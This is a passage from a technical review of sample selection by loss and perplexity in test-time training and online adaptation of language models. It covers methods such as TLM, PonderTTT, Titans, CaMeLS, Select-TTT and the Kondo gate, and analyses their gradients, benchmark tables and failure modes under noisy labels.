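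Xu and colleagues then trained a small network to set the learning rate for each layer and step. This network used correct answers during training, but not while the language model adapted. With these learning rates, prompt-only updates gave steady gains on news summaries and reading comprehension, where the prompt contains most of the information needed for the answer. On short factual questions with no accompanying text, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model got worse. This makes sense because a model can learn vocabulary and topic from a question, but the question seldom contains the fact needed to answer it.

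### The score and the weight it implies

For a prompt with perplexity P(x), TLM's selection score is

S(x) = λ · P(x)/P₀ if P(x) > P₀, and 0 otherwise

Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.10 and the threshold P₀ to e³ (about 20), which corresponds to an average loss of 3 per token. Training minimises S(x) · P(x).

This objective contains the perplexity itself and not its logarithm, which makes a large difference to the weights. Let L be the average loss per token, so that P = e^L. By the chain rule, ∇P = P · ∇L. If the program treats S as a constant during the backward pass, the gradient is

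S · ∇P = (λP/P₀) · P · ∇L = (λP²/P₀) · ∇L

The weight on the ordinary loss gradient therefore grows with the square of the perplexity. If the program also differentiates the score S, every gradient doubles, so the relative weights stay the same.

| Average loss | Perplexity | Weight if the objective uses perplexity, λP²/P₀ | Weight if it uses average loss, λP/P₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (just above the threshold) | 20 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
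| 4 | 55 | 15 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 148 | 110 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 403 | 810 | 2.0 |

A prompt at perplexity e⁵ gets about 55 times the weight of one at e³. The last column is relevant because training libraries normally compute the average loss, without the exponential. If a program multiplied the score by the average loss, the harder prompt would get only 7.4 times the weight, so a one-line difference in code can change how much a few prompts dominate.

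The gradient argument for hard samples does little to justify the squared weighting. As the loss rises from 3 to 6, the lower bound on the length of a token's logit gradient rises by about 5 percent, while the weight in the third column rises 400-fold.

The optimiser changes these weights again. Hu and colleagues used Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It moves the parameter by η · m/√v, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all gradients by the same number multiplies m and √v by that number too, so it cancels. The choice of λ = 0.10 therefore has practically no effect on training.

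Differences between prompts do not cancel, because v averages over roughly the last thousand steps at Adam's usual settings. Suppose a parameter's gradient is 1 for every ordinary prompt and 55 for one extreme prompt. The extreme prompt doubles √v, so over the following steps it moves the parameter about as far as 27 ordinary prompts normally would, instead of 55. It can also slow later learning, because each ordinary prompt after it has only half its normal effect, and this wears off over hundreds of steps. Many training programs also cap the length of the gradient, which would even out the weights of all prompts whose gradients exceed the cap.

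### How much selection adds

TLM's headline gains combine two things, the benefit of adapting to the prompts at all and the benefit of favouring hard ones. Hu and colleagues separated them on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The figures are ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with a reference answer:

| Domain | Unadapted model | Trained on all prompts | With the selection score | Part of the total gain due to the score |
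|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.2450 | 0.3190 | 0.3212 | 3% |
| Agriculture | 0.0834 | 0.1255 | 0.1319 | 13% |
| Medicine | 0.1265 | 0.2326 | 0.2372 | 4% |
| Finance | 0.2329 | 0.3222 | 0.3242 | 2% |

Training on all prompts improved the scores by 30 to 84 percent. The selection score added another 0.6 to 5.1 percent. The ablation does not report the spread between runs, so a difference as small as 0.002 on finance could be due to chance.

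The saving in compute was also small. More than 95 percent of the prompts were above the threshold, so TLM trained on nearly all of them in this setting, giving the hard ones more weight. The number of backward passes fell only from 5,000 to 4,772. With a small adapter, where a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, that saves a little over 2 percent of the total.

Even the run without the score favoured high-perplexity prompts. It minimised P(x), and since ∇P = P · ∇L, each prompt's loss gradient was already weighted by its perplexity. Adding the score changes the weight from P to P². The ablation has no run that minimised the ordinary average loss, with equal weights, so it doesn't show what favouring high perplexity contributes overall.

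Hu and colleagues provide more direct support in a preliminary experiment. They sorted the prompts by perplexity, trained on different portions of the ranking and tested each resulting model on all the prompts. High-perplexity portions helped more than low-perplexity ones, and training on prompts with very low perplexity could make the model worse. They suggest that the model already fits such text well, so more training only makes it overfit.

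Training on only the hardest prompts did not give the best results, however. In another experiment, they tried perplexity thresholds of e², e³, e⁴, e⁵ and e⁶, or about 7 to 400. The threshold e³ was best in three domains and close to the best in agriculture. Higher thresholds did worse, which they attribute to having too few prompts left to learn from. The best setting excluded only the easiest few percent of prompts. They chose it using results on the same datasets on which they report TLM's gains, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

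With a fixed perplexity threshold, the share of prompts selected depends on the model, its token vocabulary and the kind of text, whereas the percentile rule in Selective-Backprop selects a constant share. Hu and colleagues nevertheless selected prompts with a perplexity above 20 for both Llama and Qwen models.

### From offline to online

Those results come from the offline setting. Online, the gains were smaller in three of the four domains:

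| Domain | Unadapted model | TLM offline | TLM online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.2450 | 0.3212 | 0.2787 |
| Agriculture | 0.0834 | 0.1319 | 0.1579 |
| Medicine | 0.1265 | 0.2372 | 0.1340 |
| Finance | 0.2329 | 0.3242 | 0.2455 |

The online model kept 44 percent of the offline gain in geography, 14 percent in finance and 7 percent in medicine. In agriculture it did better than the offline model, and the paper does not explain why.

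Selection was much stricter online, with 1,514 backward passes instead of 5,000. Hu and colleagues attribute this to more prompts dropping below the threshold as the model learns. But the offline model also learned as it went through the prompts, and still selected 95 percent of them. Their explanation fits both results only if the offline runs scored the prompts with the original weights, or if the two settings differed in some other way.

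The online gain is smaller partly because the model has to answer the early prompts before it has learned much, which is unavoidable. The update schedule probably matters too, since one update per 100 prompts makes 50 updates over the stream, compared with thousands offline. The paper reports no online run that trained on all the prompts, which is the most important comparison for online adaptation, so the experiment cannot show whether skipping 70 percent of them helped or hurt.

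*Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later re-tested TLM as a baseline for its own method and reported even smaller gains. Jinwu Hu is an author of both papers. The test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which received each query once and had to answer it immediately.

| Test | Unadapted model | TLM in a single pass |
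|---|---|---|
| Geography (ROUGE) | 0.2441 | 0.2620 |
| Agriculture (ROUGE) | 0.0876 | 0.0956 |
| Medicine (ROUGE) | 0.1356 | 0.1372 |
| Finance (ROUGE) | 0.2251 | 0.2295 |
| Average of the four domains | 0.1731 | 0.1811 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 82.49 | 85.06 |
| MATH-500, competition problems (% correct) | 49.20 | 50.00 |
| AIME 2024, competition problems (% correct) | 3.33 | 6.67 |
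| Minerva, quantitative science (% correct) | 20.96 | 19.49 |

The average gain across the four domains is 4.6 percent, while Hu and colleagues reported at least 20 percent offline. In mathematics, only the GSM8K result is based on a sizeable number of problems, with 34 more correct answers out of 1,319. The apparent doubling on AIME comes from one more correct answer out of 30, and the fall on Minerva from four fewer out of 272, so both are weak evidence.

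Tent and EATA, which train a model to be more certain of its own output, beat TLM in geography and medicine in this re-test, although both had scored far below the unadapted model in TLM's own online experiment. Results for all these methods seem to depend heavily on implementation. Zheng and colleagues' method adds written rules to the prompt without changing the weights, and it averaged 0.2194 across the four domains.

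### What ROUGE measures

Most of the evidence for TLM consists of scores on ROUGE-Lsum, a variant of ROUGE. A program splits the generated answer and the reference answer into sentences and looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the generated answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference answer. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

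ROUGE measures wording. If the reference is "Take the tablet with food", the answer "Take the tablet without food" scores 0.8 because it shares four of five words in order, while "Swallow it during a meal" scores 0. Xu and colleagues point out that ROUGE depends on style, which a model mostly learns from example answers, and that prompt-only training does not provide these.

Length also strongly affects the score. If a 300-word answer contains 15 words of a 20-word reference in the right order, its precision is 0.05, its recall 0.75 and its score 0.09. A 60-word answer that contains only 10 of those words scores 0.25. A chat model that answers a simple farming question with a long list of advice will therefore score badly against a one-sentence reference. Training that makes the model answer more briefly can raise its score without adding knowledge.

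Some evidence suggests that the gains are partly of this kind. When Hu and colleagues adapted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to agriculture, its ROUGE-Lsum rose by 58 percent, but its BERTScore fell from 0.667 to 0.653. BERTScore matches words by the similarity of their representations in another language model, so paraphrases can also score well. Both measures rose in the other three domains, which suggests a broader improvement there.

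The reference answers also limit what a high score can mean. ChatGPT wrote the medical references, so a rising score in medicine shows that answers have moved closer to ChatGPT's wording, not that they are medically sounder. The finance dataset includes general instructions, such as the paper's sample question, a request for a Halloween outfit.

A lower loss on the reference answer does not guarantee a higher ROUGE score. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, one step with learned learning rates cut the 70-billion-parameter model's loss on the answers from 2.21 to 1.66, but its ROUGE score fell from 0.233 to 0.224.

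Tests with a single correct answer avoid most of these problems. On GSM8K, one such test, TLM's offline gains varied widely between models. Accuracy rose from 77.6 to 91.0 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, but only from 83.8 to 84.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

### What else raises a prompt's perplexity

A selection score should find prompts that have something to teach, but several causes of high perplexity have little to do with missing knowledge.

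Short prompts tend to have high perplexity because the opening words, which the model must predict with little context, make up a larger share of them. Suppose the first five tokens of any prompt have an average loss of 6, and all later ones 2.5. A ten-token prompt then has a perplexity of 70 and a hundred-token prompt one of 14.5. TLM would train on the short prompt and skip the long one, although the model predicts both equally well after the first five tokens. Many test questions are only a sentence long, which may be one reason so many exceeded the threshold.

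Rare names have a similar effect. If one surname in a twenty-token prompt adds 10 to the total loss, the average loss rises by 0.5, the perplexity rises by 65 percent, and the squared weight grows by a factor of 2.7.

Repeated formatting can change a prompt's perplexity without changing the difficulty of the question. The sample medical prompt in AdaptEval opens with a stock instruction to answer as a doctor. Suppose such an opening takes up 20 tokens with an average loss of 2, followed by a 40-token question with an average loss of 3.5. The prompt's average loss is 3, which is at the threshold. After a few dozen prompts, the model has memorized the opening and its loss there is close to 0. The prompt's average loss is now about 2.33 and its perplexity about 10, so TLM skips it, although the model predicts the question no better than before. This could account for some of the fall in backward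 passes online.

Typing errors usually raise perplexity, because a misspelt word splits into several unlikely fragments. The effect of another language is harder to predict. If the model has seen little of that language, most words are surprising, but the tokeniser also splits them into more pieces, and the later pieces are often easy to guess from the earlier ones, which lowers the average loss per token. Two prompts that say the same thing in different languages can therefore fall on different sides of the threshold.

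Such features are sometimes worth learning. A user who writes in dialect will probably do so again, and a stream of botanical questions will repeat the same plant names. Hu and colleagues want TLM to handle shifts such as specialist terms, dialect and slang. But perplexity cannot distinguish a spelling that will recur from a typo, and learning even a recurring spelling improves the answers only if the prompt and answer gradients agree.

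### Choosing fine-tuning data by perplexity

Developers also use perplexity to choose examples for ordinary fine-tuning. They have the whole dataset in advance, and every question comes with an answer, so they can decide which part of an example to score. A mathematics example may pair a familiar question with an unfamiliar solution, and a score for the full text combines the two.

In *PPL-Factory*, Zhang and Gross (2026) criticise earlier methods for scoring the entire training sequence regardless of the task. Their method computes perplexity differently for language modelling and for reasoning, and it changes its selection criterion according to how much data the developer wants to keep, rather than always taking the examples with the highest perplexity. Fine-tuning on 10 percent of the training examples gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on the full dataset, by 0.9 points on GSM8K and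 by 4.8 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. With only 1 percent of the GSM8K examples, the method outperformed other selection methods.

This is a far larger reduction than TLM achieved offline, and it saves compute. If a forward pass takes 1 unit and a backward pass 2, scoring every example once and then training on a tenth of them for three epochs takes 1.9 units per example in the dataset, compared with 9 for training on all of them for three epochs. An online model gets only part of this benefit because it cannot rank the whole dataset before it starts, and its prompts arrive without answers to score.

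The gain over the full dataset may come from using less data, regardless of which examples are kept, because fine-tuning on a large set of mediocre solutions can damage abilities the model already had. Isolating the value of choosing by perplexity would require a comparison with a model trained in the same way on a random tenth of the data.

Developers may prefer low perplexity to high when selecting text that the model wrote itself. Zheng and colleagues sample several answers to each mathematics question and group them by final result. They use the lowest-perplexity answer in the largest group as the good example, because low perplexity indicates confidence. They use the lowest-perplexity answer from the other groups as the bad example, on the grounds that confident mistakes are the most useful to correct. Selecting by high perplexity would leave those mistakes out.

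## Whether a high loss predicts a useful update

An update on a high-loss sample is useful if it improves predictions on data the model has yet to see. Let L(θ) be the average loss on such data, for instance the rest of the stream or a held-out set. The usefulness of sample i is then the fall in L that one update on it causes:

uᵢ = L(θ) − L(θ − η gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the sample's gradient and η the learning rate.

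### Length and angle

For a small step, the first-order approximation used earlier for prompts and answers gives

uᵢ ≈ η · (gᵢ · G) = η · ‖gᵢ‖ · ‖G‖ · cos φᵢ

where G is the gradient of L and φᵢ is the angle between the two gradients. ‖G‖ is the same for every sample, so samples differ in usefulness through the length of their gradient and its angle to G. The loss is a rough guide to the length, but it doesn't determine the angle. At 90 degrees an update has no first-order effect on later data. Beyond 90 degrees it does harm, and a longer gradient does more.

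The next term in the expansion is −½ η² gᵢᵀHgᵢ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. This term is usually negative, and doubling the length of gᵢ quadruples it but only doubles the first term. A long gradient that is poorly aligned with the gradient of L can therefore increase L even if the first term is slightly positive.

Consider a classifier that uses two words, "sturdy" and "broke", to predict whether a product review is positive. It has one weight per word and applies the logistic function to the weight of the word it finds to get a probability. The weight for "sturdy" is 0 because the model has not learned that word yet. The weight for "broke" is −3, so the model gives a review with that word a 5 percent chance of being positive. Suppose half of all later reviews contain "sturdy" and are positive, and the other half contain "broke" and are negative.

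| Training review | Loss | Gradient length | Angle to G | Usefulness divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sturdy", positive | 0.69 | 0.50 | 5° | 0.125 |
| "broke", positive | 3.05 | 0.95 | 95° | −0.023 |
| "broke", negative | 0.05 | 0.05 | 85° | 0.001 |

The positive review with "broke" might come from a runner who broke a personal record in new shoes. It has the highest loss and the largest gradient of the three, and it is the only one where training on it makes later predictions worse. At a learning rate of 1, the second-order term increases the damage from the 0.023 in the table to 0.036.

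Loss could still be a good score in practice. When a stream moves to a new subject, many samples have a high loss for the same reason, and training on them may also reduce the loss on the samples that follow. How often this happens has to be measured.

### A test on program code

Sim (2025), in *When to Ponder*, measured how well a loss predicts the benefit of an update in language models that read program code. The method, PonderTTT, adds a test-time training layer to GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The original network stays frozen, and only a matrix W in the new layer changes while the model reads. The layer computes a key K and a value V from the text and tries to reconstruct their difference from the key:

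L_rec = ‖LayerNorm(K·W + b) − (V − K)‖²

The model reads in chunks of 512 tokens. If a chunk's reconstruction loss exceeds a threshold, the program takes one gradient step on W and runs the chunk through the layer again. Otherwise it keeps the first result. The threshold adjusts so that about half of the chunks trigger an update.

Sim defined the benefit of an update as how much it lowers next-token loss when the model processes the same chunk again. This test is easier to pass than one on later data, because an update can lower loss on its own chunk without helping on other data.

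The correlation between reconstruction loss and benefit on Python code was 0.84 for the smallest model, 0.43 for the next and about 0.6 for the two largest. On three other programming languages it ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. But the decisions to update or skip were only slightly better than chance. The best choices would have been to update only on the half of the chunks with the largest benefit. The decisions agreed with these choices in 57.5 to 59.6 percent of cases, compared with about 52 percent for random skipping. If loss and benefit followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.84 would produce about 82 percent agreement. A few extreme chunks may account for much of the correlation, or the moving threshold may cause many of the wrong decisions.

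The next-token losses on Python show how little the gate gained:

| Model | No updates | Random half | Half chosen by loss | Best half | All chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 2.324 | 2.017 | 1.977 | 1.935 | 1.716 |
| 355M | 1.909 | 1.714 | 1.697 | 1.653 | 1.525 |
| 774M | 2.005 | 1.698 | 1.656 | 1.580 | 1.403 |
| 1.5B | 1.875 | 1.625 | 1.576 | 1.518 | 1.384 |

Sim's main result is that the gate recovers 82 to 89 percent of the gain that the best choices achieve over never updating. Updating on a random half recovers 70 to 79 percent of that gain. On Python, the gate's loss was only 1 to 3 percent lower than that of random skipping, a reduction that closes 28 to 49 percent of the gap between random and best choices. The gate did better on JavaScript and Java, which the layer had not seen in training, with a loss up to 16 percent lower than that of random skipping. On Go, its loss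 was 2 to 3 percent lower.

Updating on every chunk worked much better than updating on even the most useful half, since the other half still accounted for roughly 30 percent of the total gain. In Sim's timings, which used a batch size of 1, skipping chunks saved almost no time because the graphics processor had spare capacity. All these results come from single runs, so the smallest differences may not be reliable.

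### Surprise in models with a trainable memory

Titans, a design from Google researchers, makes such updates part of the model's architecture. Its long-term memory is a small neural network M, whose weights change as the model reads. For each token the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory's loss is ‖M(k) − v‖². *Titans* (2025) defines a token's surprise as the gradient of this loss. Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS* gives the example of the word "cat" when the memory already expects an animal, which produces only a small gradient. The update has two parts:

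Sₜ = μₜ Sₜ₋₁ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The model uses the current token to compute how much earlier surprise carries over (μ), how strongly the new surprise counts (η) and how much of the old memory fades (α).

Titans writes every token into memory without applying a threshold, and a larger gradient produces a stronger write. If the memory is a single matrix, the gradient is 2(Mk − v)kᵀ, so its length grows with the prediction error and has no upper limit, unlike the logit gradient of a classifier.

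The developers saw that a memory using the gradient alone can miss important information that comes after several very surprising tokens, because the gradient can become tiny by then. The carried-over term Sₜ₋₁ keeps the memory writing for a while after a surprise. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up, measures surprise over a window of text, because an event can be worth remembering without staying surprising throughout. Both remedies treat a single token's gradient as an unreliable sign of what to store. The step size ηₜ can also correct for this, since the model learns to set it during ordinary training and could learn to give surprising but useless tokens a small step.

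Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt a small version of the model because the original code was not public. Removing the memory lowered the score for ranking films in a recommendation task from 0.44 to 0.34. They then froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory, on its own loss, using news articles. Over 50 passes, accuracy at filling in missing words changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that it slowly got worse. Di Nepi and colleagues suggest that the frozen network's keys and values may not fit the memory as it changes. The models filled in only about 5 percent of the missing words correctly, so this is weak evidence about full-size versions, but it shows that updates driven by the memory's loss need not improve the model's predictions.

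### Why early items do not stand out

*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) examined which tokens a surprise threshold selects in a model with 15.8 million parameters. The model's test-time training layers update on all the text, and a separate cache stores selected tokens exactly for later lookup. A token is eligible for the cache if its reconstruction loss exceeds a running 95th percentile. The threshold therefore affects only what is stored, since the gradient steps use every token.

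In the test, the model reads a long text made of children's stories with an eight-digit pass key hidden in it, and has to give the key at the end. An earlier version of the paper reported large gains from the cache. Swamynathan retracted that result after finding that an indexing error had let the models copy the answer from their own input.

In the corrected experiments, when the key appeared a tenth of the way into the text, the cache held only 0 to 1 percent of its digits by the time of the question. When the key appeared halfway through a text of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, the cache held 49 to 66 percent. The layer has not yet adapted at the start of a text, so every token has a high loss and the key does not stand out. During training, the share of key digits above the threshold fell from about 38 percent to between 7 and 9 percent as Swamynathan moved the key towards the start, which is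 not much more than the 5 percent expected if the threshold picked tokens at random.

Better storage would not have been enough. Even when Swamynathan forced the cache to hold every digit, neither of the two trained versions produced the complete key in any of 450 trials. The results come from one training seed and one kind of key.

Titans uses a similar squared-error loss, so its gradients probably also start out large for almost everything. Swamynathan considers the same bias plausible there and recommends measuring it. The consequences would differ because Titans has no threshold that an early fact could fail to pass. It would write the fact into memory about as strongly as the ordinary words around it, and its learned step sizes might compensate. The SR-TTT result is a reason to check how well Titans remembers the start of a text, but not evidence that Titans forgets it.

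Selecting training samples by loss percentile, as Selective-Backprop does, could work poorly when a stream changes abruptly, because a sample's rank is a poor guide to its importance if nearly every sample has a high loss.

### Learning token weights from later questions

The dot product gᵢ · G would be the ideal score for small steps, but G depends on data that have not arrived, and computing gᵢ requires the backward pass that selection is meant to avoid. Several methods instead estimate usefulness from information that the loss does not contain.

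*Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models* (Hu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) presents CaMeLS, a method that learns which tokens of a document help a model answer questions about it later. The paper gives an example in which a token's loss does not match its usefulness. A text names Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister and then begins a new sentence with "Reports". A slightly outdated model may find "Rishi" fairly likely because Sunak was already a well-known politician, so the token that conveys the new information has a modest loss. "Reports" has a high loss because almost any word can begin a sentence, but training on it teaches the model nothing of value.

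A small language model, the weighting model, reads the document and assigns a weight wₜ to each token. Training it takes three steps:

1. The program updates a question-answering model on the weighted document: θ′ = θ − α Σ wₜ gₜ, where gₜ is the loss gradient of token t and α is the learning rate.
2. It computes the updated model's loss on a question q about the document with the known answer y, and adds a penalty D for changed predictions on unrelated web text: −log p(y | q; θ′) + 0.1 · D.
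3. It adjusts the weighting model to lower this total.

This works because of the angle between gradients. If L_q is the loss on the question, its derivative with respect to the weight wₜ is −α · gₜ · ∇L_q(θ′). Ignoring the penalty, a larger weight on a token lowers L_q exactly when the token's gradient has a positive dot product with the gradient of L_q. The weighting model learns to predict from the text alone which tokens these are.

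The weighting model from Hu, Mitchell and colleagues needs no questions during adaptation, only one forward pass per document. They trained it with an 82-million-parameter model, then used the loss weights it produced to update models of up to 6 billion parameters on streams of 1,170 to 3,001 texts. This improved question answering more than ordinary fine-tuning, which often brought no significant gain, and more than simple rules such as training only on likely factual phrases.

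Names and numbers received high weights most often, but giving every token the average weight for its part of speech removed the benefit, so a token's context also matters. Rounding all weights to one of two values reduced the benefit only slightly, which suggests that simply using or skipping each token would capture most of it.

The experiments did not test selecting tokens by loss, but ordinary fine-tuning already favours high-loss tokens somewhat because their gradients tend to be larger. CaMeLS's main limitation is that it needs a training set of documents with questions and answers. Like other weighting methods, it also saves no compute.

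### Comparing long and short context

Another approach is to look for text that the model can predict only with the help of distant passages. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling*, divide a document into chunks of 1,024 tokens and predict each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from the last 512 tokens only. The score of a chunk C is the average difference:

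U(C) = (1/|C|) · Σ |log P(xₜ | all preceding text) − log P(xₜ | last 512 tokens)|

When a random serial number first appears, its loss is high with both the short and the long context, so it adds almost nothing to the score. A character's name that last occurred several chapters ago is hard to predict from the short context and easier from the long one, so it adds a lot. If the budget allows, the program gives each chunk at least one gradient step and distributes the remaining steps according to the score.

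Qwen3 models did about as well on six long-document tasks with 8 steps in total as with 32 steps on randomly sampled positions. The task average with 8 steps was 31.3 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 38.1 for the 4-billion one and 41.9 for the 8-billion one, compared with 30.6, 38.7 and 42.2 with 32 random steps. On the 4-billion model, the 8-step method took 39 percent less time, including the extra predictions for the score.

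It is unclear how much of this is due to the score. Mei and colleagues report a 20 percent drop when they replace it with uniform sampling, but that version's results are identical to the 8-step baseline's on all three tasks. The baseline also samples from the whole document at once, so the comparison seems to remove the division into chunks as well as the score. Removing only the division caused an even larger drop. Mei and colleagues argue that a score based on loss alone would waste steps on tokens that no context could predict, but they didn't test one.

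### Using the query

Whether an update is useful also depends on what the user is going to ask. *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that update some of their weights on each chunk of a long text before answering a question about it. Normally every chunk counts equally. Wu and colleagues experimented with long chat histories for which they knew which chunks contained the answer. Strengthening the updates on those chunks raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 33.6 to 37.8 percent, while strengthening the updates on irrelevant chunks lowered it from 34.8 to 29.6 percent.

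In use, nobody has marked the relevant chunks, so the program estimates relevance. At each position c of chunk i, it feeds the model's internal state h into the frozen output layer and computes the average loss on the Q tokens of the query:

CE(i, c) = −(1/Q) · Σⱼ log p(qⱼ | h at position c of chunk i)

The chunk's score sᵢ is the average over the 10 percent of positions with the lowest values. The program then multiplies the update from chunk i by

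λᵢ = min(10, T · exp(−sᵢ/0.1) / Σₖ exp(−sₖ/0.1))

where T is the number of chunks. A low loss leads to a stronger update here, the reverse of selecting by high loss. This is no contradiction, because the score measures how well a chunk predicts the query and not how well the model predicts the chunk.

On the chat histories, accuracy was 33.4 percent without updates, 33.6 percent with equal updates and 37.4 percent with Select-TTT. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the figures were 27.2, 25.4 and 28.8 percent. The benchmark has 500 questions, so Select-TTT's gain over no updates is 20 more correct answers for the first model and 8 for the second. The chunk it ranked as most relevant contained the answer in only 20 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent when chunks were ranked by the similarity of internal states. Select-TTT needs the query before it processes the text, so a model that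 has to learn from a stream before anyone asks a question can't use it.

### Combining surprise with reward

In reinforcement learning, a model chooses an action and receives a reward, but nobody reveals the correct action. Osband (2026), in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, proposes the Kondo gate for this case. It multiplies the advantage U, meaning how far the reward exceeded expectations, by the surprisal of the chosen action a:

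χ = U · (−log π(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the model gave to the action. Osband calls this product delight. The program runs the backward pass with probability σ((χ − λ)/η), where σ is the logistic function, λ is a price for compute and η here controls how sharp the cut-off is. A simpler version keeps a fixed share of each batch with the highest delight. Either way, an unlikely action that succeeds gets a high score, and one that fails gets a negative score.

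Osband points out that loss carries no information about a gradient's direction, and analyzes the case of a choice among several actions, only one of which earns a reward. The gradient from the correct action points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Gradients from wrong actions can be large but are mostly perpendicular to that direction. With ten equally likely actions, an update that discourages a wrong one is about 84 degrees away from the best direction.

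On MNIST, where the model guessed a digit and learned only whether it was right, training on the 3 percent of samples with the highest delight gave faster progress per forward pass than training on all of them. It also needed about a hundredth of the gradient computations. Ranking by surprisal alone failed. Late in training, the gate kept digits the model classified correctly but without certainty, and skipped its confident mistakes. Osband counted gradient computations instead of measuring time, and the largest models in these experiments had only about 100,000 parameters.

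The gate can fail if rewards are erratic. Suppose one slot machine always pays $1, and another pays $50 with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise nothing, an average of $0.50. A model that has learned to choose the second machine 1 percent of the time will occasionally win there. With an expected reward of $1, that win has an advantage of 49, a surprisal of 4.6 and a delight of about 225. The gate therefore selects this sample ahead of almost any other, and the update makes the model more likely to choose the worse machine. No score computed from only a single reward and the model's own probabilities can distinguish a lucky win from the discovery of a better action.

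## Noise, outliers and the loss that training cannot remove

Selection by loss favors mislabeled samples for much the same reason that the Kondo gate favors lucky wins. Both look informative only because their targets were improbable. The case for training on high-loss samples depends on the loss being reducible, meaning that further learning could lower it in a way that carries over to new data.

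Suppose that for inputs of a certain kind the answer varies. Answer k occurs with probability π_k, and the model gives it the probability p_k. The average loss on such inputs has two parts:

−Σ π_k log p_k = −Σ π_k log π_k + Σ π_k log(π_k / p_k)

The first term on the right, the irreducible loss, is the entropy of the answers. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can't lower it. The second term is the reducible loss, which falls to zero when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. A selection program measures only the total, and only for one sample at a time.

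### Selecting nothing but errors

Suppose an image classifier with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and each of the other nine about 0.011. One label in ten is wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes.

| Label | Share of images | Probability of the label | Loss | Length of the logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.11 |
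| Wrong | 10% | 0.011 | 4.50 | 1.34 |

If the program selects the tenth of the images with the highest loss, it selects all of the wrong labels and nothing else.

This model's probabilities already match the label frequencies, so its average loss of 0.545 is entirely irreducible. Its average logit gradient over all the images is zero, so ordinary training would leave it unchanged on average. Over the selected images, the average gradient is 0.9 for the true class and −0.1 for each of the others, so the update lowers the score of the true class and raises the scores of the other nine.

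Selective-Backprop uses a gentler rule, which does less damage. If a share ε of the samples is mislabeled and all of them have a higher loss than any correctly labeled sample, a share 1 − (1 − ε)^(β+1) of the selected samples is mislabeled. With ε = 0.1 and β = 2, that is 27 percent.

Real networks come close to the extreme case. In *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021), Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues gave random labels to 10 percent of the images in three datasets and trained small networks on the highest-loss images of each batch. Those images were overwhelmingly mislabelled, and accuracy was far lower than with random selection.

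### Wrong labels, shuffled pixels and random images

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, compared several kinds of corruption. They trained a large image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs after corrupting either a quarter or half of the 50,000 training images. One version replaced labels with random ones, another rearranged the pixels of the affected images, and a third replaced images with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the original pixels. The test images stayed clean. The table gives the best test error in percent, averaged over five runs:

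| Corruption | Ordinary training | Selective-Backprop, 50% selected | Selective-Backprop, 33% selected | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.39 | 4.81 |
| Random labels, 25% | 8.53 | 9.03 | 12.28 | 8.65 |
| Random labels, 50% | 13.27 | 14.66 | 33.73 | 13.20 |
| Shuffled pixels, 25% | 4.98 | 5.48 | 6.31 | 5.71 |
| Shuffled pixels, 50% | 6.88 | 7.71 | 9.95 | 6.95 |
| Gaussian images, 25% | 5.27 | 5.68 | 7.18 | 5.35 |
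| Gaussian images, 50% | 6.72 | 8.47 | 17.92 | 6.89 |

On clean data, training on a third of the images barely raised the error. With half of the labels randomised, training on a third of the images raised the error from 13.27 to 33.73 percent, while training on half of the images raised it only to 14.66 percent.

The formula above suggests why selecting a third of the images instead of half matters so much. A random label is correct one time in ten, so 45 percent of the labels were wrong. In the full dataset, images of a given class therefore have the correct label 11 times as often as any particular wrong one. If every wrong label has a higher loss than every correct one, this ratio falls to 3.9 when the program selects half of the images and to 1.8 when it selects a third. The real ratios were probably somewhat higher, because the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap.

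When half of the images were corrupt, shuffled pixels harmed Selective-Backprop the least. All the affected images had their pixels rearranged in the same way, so their overall colours still carried some information about the class that a network could learn from.

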